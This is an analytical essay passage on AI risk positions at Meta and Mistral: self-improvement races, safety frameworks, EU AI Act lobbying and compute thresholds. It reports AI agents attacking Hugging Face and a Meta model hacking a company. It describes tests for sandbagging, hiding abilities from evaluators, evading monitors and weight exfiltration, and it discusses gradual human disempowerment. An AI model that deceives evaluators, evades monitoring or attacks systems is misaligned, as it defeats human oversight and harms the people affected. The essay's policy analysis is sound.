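Whether rivals can check the leader's power by copying its advances depends on how fast the efficiency gain arrives. Suppose efficiency rises at a steady exponential rate and rivals are always three months behind. If the hundredfold gain takes two years, the leader is never more than about 1.8 times as efficient as its rivals, and its 2% of compute gives it about 3.5% of total effective compute. If the gain takes six months, the leader becomes 10 times as efficient and has 17%. If it takes three months or less, the leader reaches 67% before rivals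 have copied anything, and it might then use its lead to stop them from catching up.

AISI's gap of four to seven months suggests that rivals quickly catch up with the models that companies sell to the public. One way to do this is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suspect that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 this way. Outsiders can't distill a system that a lab uses only internally. Zuckerberg's warning about labs that keep powerful models to themselves is strongest here, because secrecy would keep *g* high for one company. (Meta itself has promised to release only some of its models openly.) Publishing the gain would remove the advantage, but it would also let anyone with a data center run a self-improving system, and nobody could reverse that.

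Effective compute is also only a rough measure of power. A system with 67% of it might still be unable to run factories or win a war, and a system with far less could do great harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face surely used a negligible share of the world's compute.

The essay is vaguer about what to do if self-improvement goes wrong. Zuckerberg wants labs to watch an AI's objectives carefully and, if they see signs of harmful behavior, "coordinate and adjust appropriately." But by his own reasoning, a lab that was the only one to cut back on self-improvement would fall behind. So the labs would have to cut back together, which looks a lot like the coordinated slowdown he warns against elsewhere in the essay.

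### Agents that check each other and leave people out

Even a perfect balance of power among AI agents would not guarantee that people keep any power. Aguirre told Chan and Ortutay that Meta's path is "ultimately one of human replacement and disempowerment." In his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz describes how people could lose power even if every agent does what its user wants. They would voluntarily hand over more and more decisions until AIs controlled the future and most of its resources.

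Competition could drive this process. Suppose two shops each have an agent that can set prices and order stock. An owner who approves every decision will be slower and will lose customers to one who lets the agent act without approval. Neither agent has disobeyed anyone, and the two shops check each other as Zuckerberg hopes. But if this continues, the owners may eventually no longer understand their businesses well enough to take back control. The same pressure would apply to armies and governments.

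Agents might also fail to check each other, as when most of the OpenAI agents on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. This is only modest evidence against Zuckerberg's argument, because those agents came from one company and were working on the same test. He wants agents with different goals and several labs whose models have different values.

One answer in the essay is the rule that people must direct most of the world's compute. The goal is right, but Zuckerberg doesn't explain who would enforce the rule, or whether an agent that makes all of its owner's decisions still counts as directed by a person. He also argues that billions of people won't adopt agents they can't trust, so wide adoption would mean that developers had solved alignment, which he defines as serving each user's goals. This doesn't answer Mowshowitz, because people can trust an agent for good reasons and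 still hand over too much control.

His economic answer is that compute will always be limited, so using it to automate an existing job means giving up something else it could do. If AI can invent enormously valuable things, he argues, it will make more sense to use it for that and leave many jobs to people. This is a version of comparative advantage, and it does suggest that people would still have work, but not that the work would pay well. If a dollar of compute can do an hour of someone's job, an employer has little reason to pay a person much more than a dollar for that hour. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, raised a related problem with the 2025 version of the plan. Futurism quotes him as saying that business owners who receive superintelligence "will personally choose to automate others' work, if they can."

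Zuckerberg's plan may spread power less widely than it sounds. An essay in Tech Policy Press agrees with him that a single superintelligence would be dangerous, but argues that billions of personal agents would still depend on infrastructure that a handful of companies control. Open weights reduce that dependence only for people who have the hardware to run them. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who supports open models, told Chan and Ortutay that if everyone used AI systems designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if those systems were fully open.

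## Meta from open models to a superintelligence lab

Zuckerberg's case for giving superintelligence to everybody grew out of Meta's practice, from 2023 to 2025, of publishing the weights of its best language models. In those years, two of the company's best-known executives told the public not to worry about extinction. By November 2026 both executives had left, Meta was keeping some of its models closed, and the head of its AI work was warning that people could lose control of the technology.

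### Early dismissals and open models

Meta offered the first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone leaked the weights online about a week later. In July, Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download, with few limits on commercial use. It released larger models the same way in 2024, and Llama 4 in April 2025.

LeCun denied the risk, telling the BBC in June 2023 that the idea of AI taking over the world was "preposterously ridiculous." Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then Meta's president of global affairs, made a narrower claim that deferred the risk to future models. He said on BBC radio the day after the Llama 2 release that the existential warnings were about models that did not exist yet, and that the ones Meta was publishing were in many ways "quite stupid." That was a fair description of Llama 2, but the argument that a model is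 safe to publish because it is stupid will stop applying as models improve.

Zuckerberg conceded on a podcast in 2024 that a significant change in capabilities might make open release unsafe (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). He had been much more dismissive in 2017, when he said that people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" were "pretty irresponsible."

### The first safety framework and the EU code

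At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and other companies promised to publish thresholds beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. Meta responded the following February with its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025). In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, welcomed Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release as a "refreshing concession," but pointed out that the company had already committed to setting such limits.

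The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not loss of control. Meta said it wanted to concentrate on the most urgent outcomes and not spread its efforts across "theoretical risks" that its technology might not plausibly present. So while LeCun was still its chief AI scientist, Meta accepted catastrophic misuse as a serious possibility but had no test for a model that might act against its developers' wishes.

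In July 2025 the European Union published a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its safety chapter lists loss of control as one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. On July 18 Joel Kaplan, who had succeeded Clegg that January, announced that Meta would not sign the code. He said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went far beyond the Act.

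Kaplan's objection is to a remedy and doesn't show what he thinks of the danger. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta could have signed only that chapter too if it had objected just to the chapters on copyright and transparency. After refusing to sign, Meta still had to comply with the AI Act and had to find its own way of showing that it did.

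### The turn of mid-2025

Llama 4 had disappointed many developers, and Zuckerberg responded by rebuilding Meta's AI organization. *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Zuckerberg put all of it under a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, on June 30, 2025. He hired Alexandr Wang, who had run the data-labeling company Scale AI, to lead the division as part of a $14.3 billion deal with Scale. Zuckerberg told staff that superintelligence was "coming into sight" and named 11 researchers he had recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

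Earlier that year, Wang had published *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on the dangers of superintelligence, with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. It proposed that rival states deter one another from racing for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the paper in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* and agreed that even people who doubt the existential risk should expect superintelligence to be highly destabilizing.

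Zuckerberg published a memo on July 30, twelve days after Meta refused the EU code. He wrote that superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source," according to Nolan. He also said Meta had seen "early glimpses of self-improvement" in its models, Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs* reports.

The memo is ambiguous evidence of worry about safety. Publishing a model lets competitors copy it, a drawback that Zuckerberg had played down in 2024 because Meta didn't sell access to its models. Meta had since spent billions to catch up, which gave it more reason to keep its results to itself. Safety concerns and commercial interests now both favored more caution about publishing models, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

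LeCun announced in November 2025 that he would leave Meta at the end of the year, after twelve years there, to found what became AMI Labs. He said he was leaving because he wanted to build systems that understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan, and because many of their uses lay outside Meta's business. Both sides were friendly in public about his departure, and LeCun thanked Zuckerberg and said Meta would be a partner of the new company.

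LeCun was blunter in an interview with the Financial Times in January 2026. The reorganization had placed him under Wang, whom he called inexperienced in research, and he said the new recruits were "completely LLM-pilled," meaning convinced that large language models lead to superintelligence. He considers these models a dead end. Meta has said much less about the disagreement, so most of what is known comes from LeCun. He was Meta's most prominent skeptic of AI risk, but he left because of a disagreement about research, and none of his reasons concerned extinction.

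### Loss of control enters the framework

In April 2026 Meta replaced the first framework with Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The company's announcement described it as "significantly updated and more rigorous," with a new section on loss of control (Meta published it alongside its first new model in a year). The two versions compare as follows:

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
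| Risks covered | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| "High" risk | Model gives significant help toward a threat scenario but does not make it possible | Model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario if deployed |
| Response to high risk | "Do not release"; reduce the risk to moderate | "Deploy with mitigations" that reduce the risk to moderate |
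| "Critical" risk | Model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | The same, or continued development could itself contribute to a threat scenario |
| Response to critical risk | "Stop development" until Meta identifies adequate mitigations | "Develop with Mitigations" once Meta has put them in place and validated them |
| Who approves release | A leadership team | The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk |

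The new rules are not clearly weaker than the old ones, although their labels sound more permissive. Both versions let Meta continue once it has reduced the risk. The 2025 version limited access to a critical model to a small number of experts, and the 2026 version no longer specifies this limit. But the 2026 version calls for working mitigations, while the 2025 version called only for Meta to identify them. The 2026 version also counts a model as dangerous when it is a material factor in an attack, even if the attack was possible without it.

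Like the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Meta counts something as loss of control only if people have no feasible way of getting control back. It doesn't try to list the disasters that might follow. In a footnote, Meta assumes that "catastrophic harm would eventually materialize," because it isn't realistic to expect a system nobody controls to keep behaving as intended. LeCun would probably reject that assumption, which Meta published a few months after he left.

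The tests concern possible failures in Meta's ability to evaluate a model before release and to monitor it afterwards. Both kinds of test have an easy stage and a hard one. At the easy stage, testers check whether a model can do software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, deliberately do worse on a test when prompted to, or carry out a hidden side task without spoiling its main one. A model that can do any of these goes on to the hard stage, where testers check whether it can do the work of a senior research engineer at Meta, hide its abilities from evaluators unnoticed, or get past a monitoring system undetected.

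Two hours of software work was a low threshold by 2026, so the hard stage probably matters most. Some of the example limits are also lenient. Models that reach certain abilities must score at least 40% on MASK, a test of whether they lie under pressure, and at most 50% on the Agent Misalignment test. If the second score counts misbehavior, as the name suggests, a model could misbehave in half of the trials and still pass. Meta says it may revise these numbers and that they are only one part of its assessment.

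Meta also lists dangers that it can't yet test rigorously. One is that a model copies its own weights out of the company or acquires money and computing power "as an instrumental means" to its objectives. This is instrumental convergence, which LeCun told Stuart Russell in 2019 would matter only in a fantasy world. Another is that people gradually stop supervising AI because they depend on it and lose the skill to do it.

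### Muse Spark and the hacking incident

Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from the new division, on April 8, 2026. The model was closed, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy. According to Fortune (2026), Meta claimed it could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. Some of that gain surely came from catching up with rivals, but it suggests how quickly the efficiency gains that worry Zuckerberg can arrive.

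Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* judged the remaining risk acceptable in all three areas. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* assigned the same risk levels to a version that coordinates several agents on one question. On July 9, Meta (2026) reported that Muse Spark 1.1 had crossed the "high risk" threshold before mitigations, except for loss of control, where it stayed at "moderate or lower." Meta released the model after concluding that its safeguards brought every risk down to that level.

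These reports contain much more about danger than Meta published in the Llama years, but Meta ran the process and graded the results itself. According to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026), the White House was urging Meta in June to submit its models for government review, as OpenAI, Google and others already did.

In early August, days before Zuckerberg's essay on concentrated power, news broke that a Meta model had hacked another company. Chan and Ortutay counted it among at least three recent cases of AI models hacking companies. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute asked why Meta thought that it, or anyone, could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable."

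Much less is public about this incident than about OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, too little to tell whether the model misbehaved or was poorly contained. The incident also doesn't prove that Meta's July rating was wrong, because the framework only counts loss of control that is practically irreversible, and its tests measure whether a model can deceive evaluators and monitors. Meta had put breaking out of containment on a list of dangers set aside for more research, which now looks like a mistake. The framework also commits Meta to promptly updating a model's safety report if a major incident materially changes its assessment of the risk.

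### Some open releases and a board committee

On August 10, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and promised to do the same for a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Axios described the two as the largest American open models. MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models* had reported in April that Meta would release its new models closed at first, partly to manage safety risks, and publish open versions later, so the August announcement was less of a reversal than it seemed.

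The delay gives Meta time to find problems, but it doesn't solve the main one, which is that anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to remove its refusals. Muse Spark 1.1 was acceptable only because of its safeguards, and Meta's framework requires testers to assume that users of an open model will try to remove them. So an open version of Muse Spark 1.2 can meet Meta's rules only if it lacks the dangerous abilities or if its safeguards survive retraining, which is very hard to achieve.

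Zuckerberg also gave a new independent committee of Meta's board the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and audit whether releases meet them. An outside check was needed because, under the April framework, Wang oversaw the whole safety process while also being responsible for producing competitive models. Heath (2026), in *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto*, calls the committee meaningful but notes that Zuckerberg's special voting shares let him effectively choose the board. Heath thinks the test will be whether the committee can stop a release when commercial pressure is highest.

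Zuckerberg did not join Amodei, Altman and Musk when they called for a coordinated slowdown in September. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) quotes him saying that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models at a safe pace, partly because it faces significant liability. He said Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months to make it safe and secure, adding, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would."

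Such a delay is a real sacrifice, and acting alone is better than waiting for everyone. But delaying a product addresses harm to its users and does little about a race in self-improvement. Zuckerberg himself had written in August that any lab that held back in that race would fall behind.

### Wang's warning

On November 22, two days after the announcement of the Riemann proof, Wang published a short essay on X. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) quotes the main passages. Wang wrote that superintelligence was coming soon and that what humanity did in the next year would matter enormously. He found it hard to imagine how people could "maintain control over fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" or control a system "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field."

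He then attacked a belief in the industry that this outcome is inevitable, calling it a "particular form of lazy thinking." He argued that companies would have to act in meaningfully different ways to leave the "default path." "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote, and the aim should be technology that gives all humans more agency.

The podcaster Jon Favreau responded by urging officials to stop the labs from handing control to machines. Wang replied that his warning was not unique and that he was proud of Meta's safety work. He also pointed to Zuckerberg's call for labs to keep most of their compute for serving people.

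The first claim about control concerns *unconstrained* self-improvement, so a lab could accept it and continue with limits. The second concerns how capable a system is, and limits on the development process would not obviously help once somebody had built it. Taken literally, the second claim suggests that nobody should build such a system until they know how to control it, which is close to the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Wang, who runs a division with superintelligence in its name, didn't go that far. He also gave no probability, and "hard to imagine" expresses an intuition more than an argument.

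Zuckerberg's August essay already contained much of the substance. He too wanted an outcome in which "humanity maintains control over superintelligence", and feared a single self-improving system. They differed most on the main problem. Zuckerberg thought it was who holds the power and expected wide distribution to keep people safe, while Wang doubted that people could control such a system at all. If Wang is right, giving one to everybody would multiply the problem. They can both be right only if "personal superintelligence" means something far weaker than the thousandfold system Wang described.

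Zuckerberg had also written that he did not understand why anyone who expected AI to take most jobs and make people largely irrelevant "would rush to build that future." Wang would presumably answer that the future isn't fixed and that Meta can help build a better one, and Amodei could say the same about Anthropic.

### The handover dispute

Wang did not name a company, but *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) presented the remark as part of a wider reaction against Anthropic. Altman had also said that month that he wanted people "to have the agency over the future." Citing people familiar with internal discussions, Mills reported that some Anthropic employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Dean Ball of OpenAI told Mills that this view was extraordinarily common in AI safety circles, though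 not everyone who expects a handover welcomes it.

Mills also collected Amodei's past remarks. In February 2026 Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay he described one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

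An Anthropic spokesperson answered that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei then called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, as Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its story.

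Amodei's distinction is sound, and most of the quoted remarks fit it. A government can order self-driving cars off the road next week, but it might never regain control of an economy that AI systems had run for a generation. The 2024 passage is harder to reconcile with the distinction, although Amodei offered it only as a possibility. The spokesperson's reply concerned Amodei's statements and Claude's training, while Mills was reporting what some employees believe, so both accounts may be accurate.

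A voluntary handover that people could never reverse would be an existential outcome even if nobody died. Meta's framework is poorly suited to catching such a handover, because it covers only harms that are immediate or impossible to remedy and leaves gradual harms to other processes. Meta's products could contribute to one, since Zuckerberg wants billions of people to have agents working for them around the clock. Wang's criticism therefore applies to Meta as well as to Anthropic, a rival that had gone public three days before he published it.

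### What changed at Meta

Clegg and LeCun left Meta, and LeCun still said in 2026 that he had "zero concerns." Wang was writing about the dangers of superintelligence before he joined. Neither LeCun nor Wang appears to have changed his mind, so much of the difference between Meta's statements in 2023 and 2026 comes from who was making them. New hires may also explain a change among the staff. Nobody at Meta signed the extinction statement in 2023, but according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Meta employees signed the 2026 letter on pacing automated AI development. By then Meta had hired heavily from labs where such worries were common.

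Zuckerberg has led Meta throughout this period, so he is the best person to examine for a change of belief. In 2017 he called doomsday talk irresponsible, and in 2026 he wrote that AI could put humanity in peril. His view has probably changed, though he still doesn't say how likely he thinks that outcome is.

The addition of loss of control to the framework is weaker evidence of what Meta's leaders believe than it looks. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including a model's evasion of its developer's control, so Meta would have had to write something on the subject whatever its leaders believed. The footnote's assumption that catastrophe would eventually follow is stronger evidence, because the law did not require it.

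Of Meta's positions, its resistance to safeguards designed by outsiders has changed least. It refused to sign the EU code in 2025, and in the autumn of 2026 it declined a coordinated slowdown and did not sign the Paris Call. It prefers a board committee, its own framework and a promise about how it will use its compute, all of which Zuckerberg could weaken. Its one big change was to publish model weights selectively instead of by default.

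Meta's leaders have expressed all four kinds of skepticism, moving from LeCun's denial and Clegg's deferral to redescription and remedy skepticism. Most of the redescription comes from Zuckerberg, who accepts that there is a grave danger but objects to calling it doom. Wang is hard to call a skeptic, at least about the danger.

Decisions that went against Meta's commercial interests would be better evidence of how much the company has changed. Closing Muse Spark was not clearly one of them, because it also protected Meta's technology, and the company's shares rose 6% that day. The months-long delay of the Muse agent is a better example, but the explanation for it comes from Zuckerberg, who gave it while arguing that Meta didn't need to join a slowdown.

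## Mistral's rejection of existential risk and its lobbying on the EU AI Act

Mistral signed the EU code of practice that Meta refused to sign in July 2025, although its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, is more dismissive of the risk of extinction from AI than Mark Zuckerberg now is. Mensch worked at Google DeepMind before founding Mistral in Paris in April 2023 with two researchers from Meta. Within months, the company was opposing the parts of the EU's AI Act that would have regulated models like its own.

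### Why Mensch doubts the danger

At a Sifted conference in 2023, Mensch said that Mistral's models were tools, "almost as a programming language," which people could use to make good or bad software. Sifted reported that the company's first model would give detailed instructions for making a bomb, which ChatGPT refused to do. "It was not a mistake," Mensch said, arguing that the safest approach was to build a model that could answer any prompt. That November, he compared models to the programming language C (statement reproduced in Willison 2023). He argued that governments ban malware but don't regulate the language used to write it, and that they should likewise regulate the uses of AI rather than the "engine."

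The comparison between a language model and a programming language was fairly good for a small model in 2023, but it gets worse as models improve. C is little help to someone who doesn't know how to write malware, while a language model can supply the missing knowledge. An agent built on a language model also chooses many of its own steps. Rules about use add little protection against the worst misuse, since making a biological weapon is already a crime.

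In April 2024 Mensch told the New York Times that talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was "about creating God," and that as a strong atheist he didn't believe in it (Hogg 2024, *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs' obsession with AI*). His remarks may explain why some people find AGI attractive, but they are not evidence about whether anyone can build it. AGI usually means AI that does most tasks as well as people, which requires nothing supernatural. In the same interview, Mensch predicted that AI would force workers to retrain within about two years.

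Mensch's forecasts have since become more dramatic. In May 2026 he told a French parliamentary inquiry under oath that Mistral's engineers no longer wrote code themselves, and that within three to four years Europe would spend the equivalent of 10% of its payroll on AI (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Arthur Mensch*, 2026). He called the likely mix of lost jobs, scarce electricity and trade deficits "explosive." So he expects some of the upheaval that people associate with AGI, though he rejects the term.

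Mensch was more explicit about extinction at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He said extreme risks were "still science fiction" and that American executives brought them up as a distraction. He thought the real near-term risk was that a few companies' AI assistants would influence how people think and vote. The word "still" leaves open whether he thinks extinction is impossible or only far off.

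The inquiry also asked him about Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding security flaws. Mensch said one American competitor was very good at "marketing de la peur" (fear marketing). He said that hacking ability had been rising predictably at every lab for six months, and that Mistral's own models could find all the flaws credited to Mythos. Finding a flaw is much easier once someone has published it, so this doesn't show that Mistral's models are as good as Mythos. If they are, Anthropic looks less exceptional, but the danger is greater because more companies can create it.

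He also told the inquiry that people stay "in the loop" for important decisions, and that about ten designers at Mistral work on how people and machines interact. But he admitted that this is difficult because people are a bit lazy and think less the more a machine does for them. That supports Zvi Mowshowitz's worry that people will gradually hand over control to obedient machines.

### How the fight over foundation models unfolded

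The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, mostly regulated AI systems according to their use. A system that screened job applicants would face strict duties, for example, while a spam filter would face almost none. ChatGPT didn't fit this scheme well because people could use it for nearly anything. In June 2023, the European Parliament therefore voted to add duties for developers of foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other companies build products on. Developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, even when they released a model under an open license.

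Cédric O, France's digital minister until May 2022, led Mistral's response. He was a co-founder and shareholder through his consulting company, and advised Mistral on public affairs from April 2023 to February 2024. At the end of June 2023 he helped launch an open letter in which about 150 European companies warned that the draft AI Act would jeopardize Europe's competitiveness and "technological sovereignty." AI Business' *France* quotes his claim that the Parliament's approach "de facto prohibits the emergence of European" language models. This was an exaggeration, since the text required developers to assess and document their models but did not forbid them to build any.

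Mistral had remarkable access for a company with 22 employees. According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, Mistral's representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department little more than two months after the company was founded. Mistral also attended a dinner with President Emmanuel Macron, and both Mensch and O sat on the French government's advisory committee on generative AI. The German startup Aleph Alpha met German ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November.

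Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) uses internal documents to describe how the large American companies also lobbied to limit the rules on foundation models.

Mensch's comparison with C appeared on November 16. Two days later, Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) took much the same position. It said the risk lay in how AI is applied, not in the technology itself (full text in Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*). Reuters' *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023) highlighted the paper's main proposal, "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct." Developers would publish a description of each model and its limits, and would face no penalties at first.

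Negotiators reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks. The Act would regulate models, which Mistral had opposed, but most developers would only have to document their models and respect copyright. The more demanding duties would apply to a small group of top developers. Mensch told Le Monde that the final text was "perfectly manageable for us."

### The threshold of 10^25 operations

The Act classifies the most capable general-purpose models as having "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model is an exception.

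A common estimate of the number of operations is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens takes about 3.4 × 10^23 operations, roughly one-thirtieth of the threshold. A model with 200 billion parameters reaches the threshold at about 8.3 trillion tokens. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that GPT-4 was the only system above the threshold.

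| Duty under the Act | Closed model below the threshold | Open model below the threshold | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing for systemic risks, including simulated attacks, and reducing those risks | No | No | Yes |
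| Reporting serious incidents and securing the model against theft | No | No | Yes |

The AI Act exempts open models from some documentation requirements, but those classed as posing systemic risk must still meet all the safety obligations. The exemption also requires a free and open-source license, which Mistral has not used for all the weights it has published.

O still objected to the threshold when he testified to the same inquiry in May 2026. He argued that it makes no sense to regulate a technology by its power when the same power could serve weather forecasters or produce cat videos (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Cédric O*, 2026). He said there is no law on hammers, only one against hitting people with them. Cyrielle Chatelain, who was questioning him, replied that a hammer doesn't decide where to strike.

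He is right that computing power is a crude measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less training, so a fixed threshold will miss some dangerous models and catch some harmless ones. The advantage of using computing power is that a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities. The rule also covers only general-purpose models, so a specialized weather model would be exempt however much computing power it used.

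O told the inquiry that developers above the threshold must ask for authorization, but the Act requires only that they notify the Commission. He also worried about the burden on small companies, but training a model that reaches the threshold of 10^25 operations is expensive. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so the training would take about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million at $2 an hour. A company with that budget can probably afford some safety testing. Mensch said five of Mistral's 1,000 employees worked on compliance with all the regulations that apply to it, which he called manageable but a deterrent to new founders.

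### How much influence Mistral had

The records show that Mistral had access to senior officials and that France took a position similar to Mistral's, but they don't show that the access led to the position. Corporate Europe Observatory goes further, concluding that lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales." According to PYMNTS, Catherine Morin-Desailly said in the French Senate that it was known that Cédric O and Mistral had influenced the government's position.

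The best documents concern Germany. Another campaign group, LobbyControl, obtained papers in which Aleph Alpha insisted that the law should regulate applications rather than models. That view became the German government's position. The most striking French evidence is a post by Stanislas Polu, who attended the dinner with Macron. He marveled that he could say something one week and see the head of state make an announcement based on it the next. But Polu ran a different startup, Dust, and the post doesn't mention the Act.

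France also had its own reasons. It wanted a national AI champion, and the Commission's original plan, two years before Mistral existed, was to regulate uses of AI. Mistral probably had some influence, since a government that wants a national champion will ask that company what it needs, but how much is unknown.

The lobbying looked worse because O had been a minister. In 2022, while in office, he told a New York conference that "we need more regulation." Corporate Europe Observatory reports that after he left office, France's ethics authority barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government or owning shares in tech companies. It put his reported gain on his Mistral shares at €23 million. Fortune (2023) quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute telling O that former officeholders should stay out of politics related to their old portfolios.

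O told the inquiry that his views had not changed "one iota" and that he had always thought Europe too afraid of innovation. He said the provisions he objected to were introduced only in September 2023, long after he had left government. That date may fit the later plan to rank models by power. But the Parliament had already voted for duties on models in June, and he attacked that draft in his open letter the same month.

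His 2022 remark is easier to reconcile with his defense, because someone can want strict rules for uses of AI and none for AI models. In 2026 he regretted that the EU was postponing its rules for high-risk uses, including products for children, although he said those rules would hurt his new education company. That supports his claim that his view has been consistent, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest in 2023.

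### The Microsoft deal

In February 2024, two months after the compromise, Microsoft announced that it would invest €15 million in Mistral and distribute its models through the Azure cloud. Mistral's critics felt deceived because it had argued for a lighter law so that Europe could have AI companies independent of the large American ones. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the companies were already preparing the deal during the negotiations on the Act. He reported that people involved had noticed the American companies lobbying less toward the end, as Mistral did the "dirty work" for them.

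Euronews (2025) later wrote that Microsoft had "invested heavily" in Mistral, which is misleading. Mistral was worth around €2 billion at the time of the deal, so Microsoft's €15 million would have bought less than 1% of it. Access to Azure's customers was probably worth more to Mistral than the money. In May 2024 the British competition authority decided that the deal did not give Microsoft enough influence to justify a merger investigation.

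The outcome also counts against the theory that Mistral was a front for Microsoft. A law with no duties for models would have suited both companies, but the final compromise spared Mistral and covered GPT-4, which Microsoft's partner OpenAI had built. Microsoft may well have welcomed Mistral's campaign without directing it.

### The call for delay and the code of practice

On July 3, 2025, Mensch and the heads of more than 40 other European companies, including Airbus and ASML, published an open letter asking the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years. The pause would have covered the duties for general-purpose models, due to take effect that August, and the rules for high-risk uses, due a year later. Pausing the rules for high-risk uses is hard to reconcile with Mensch's 2023 argument that governments should regulate uses of AI and leave the models alone.

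The Commission refused and published the code of practice a week after the letter. Mistral soon announced that it would sign all three chapters. Signing gave the company a recognized way to show compliance with a law that already applied to it, so its decision is weak evidence that Mensch had changed his mind about the danger.

The chapters on transparency and copyright applied to Mistral immediately. The safety chapter binds a signer only if it has a model with systemic risk. A developer in that position has to:

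- write a safety framework that says which levels of risk it will not accept;
- test each model for four risks, which are chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation;
- send the EU's AI Office a report before releasing the model, usually with results from independent evaluators;
- report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

Mistral agreed to test its most capable models for loss of control about seven months before Mensch dismissed talk of extreme risks as a distraction. Harmful manipulation, however, is close to the danger he takes most seriously.

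Outsiders can't easily tell when the safety chapter began to apply to Mistral. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, but the Act gives models from before August 2025 two more years to comply. Mistral trained Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. At the speed assumed above for an H100, those chips would cross the threshold in a little over three months, but Mistral didn't say how long training took. Any model that matches the leading American models will almost certainly exceed the threshold.

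### What Mistral has published about safety

The 2023 paper on Mistral's first model included a small safety test, in which the model declined all 175 harmful prompts when it was also given a recommended instruction to behave carefully. Because the weights were open, anyone could leave that instruction out, as the people who got bomb-making advice presumably did. In 2024 Mistral began offering developers a separate tool that sorts text into categories such as violence, self-harm and criminal content. Both measures address ordinary product safety more than catastrophic risk.

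Mistral has published much less about whether its stronger models could help someone make a weapon or could evade human control. Like Meta, it promised in Seoul to publish a framework for these risks by February 2025. METR's 2025 list of twelve companies with published frameworks included Meta, Microsoft and xAI but not Mistral. When Mistral announced Large 3, it described the model's performance and price but gave no results from tests for dangerous abilities. The code requires companies to publish summaries of their safety reports only where this is needed to reduce systemic risk, so Mistral may have told regulators more than it has told the public.

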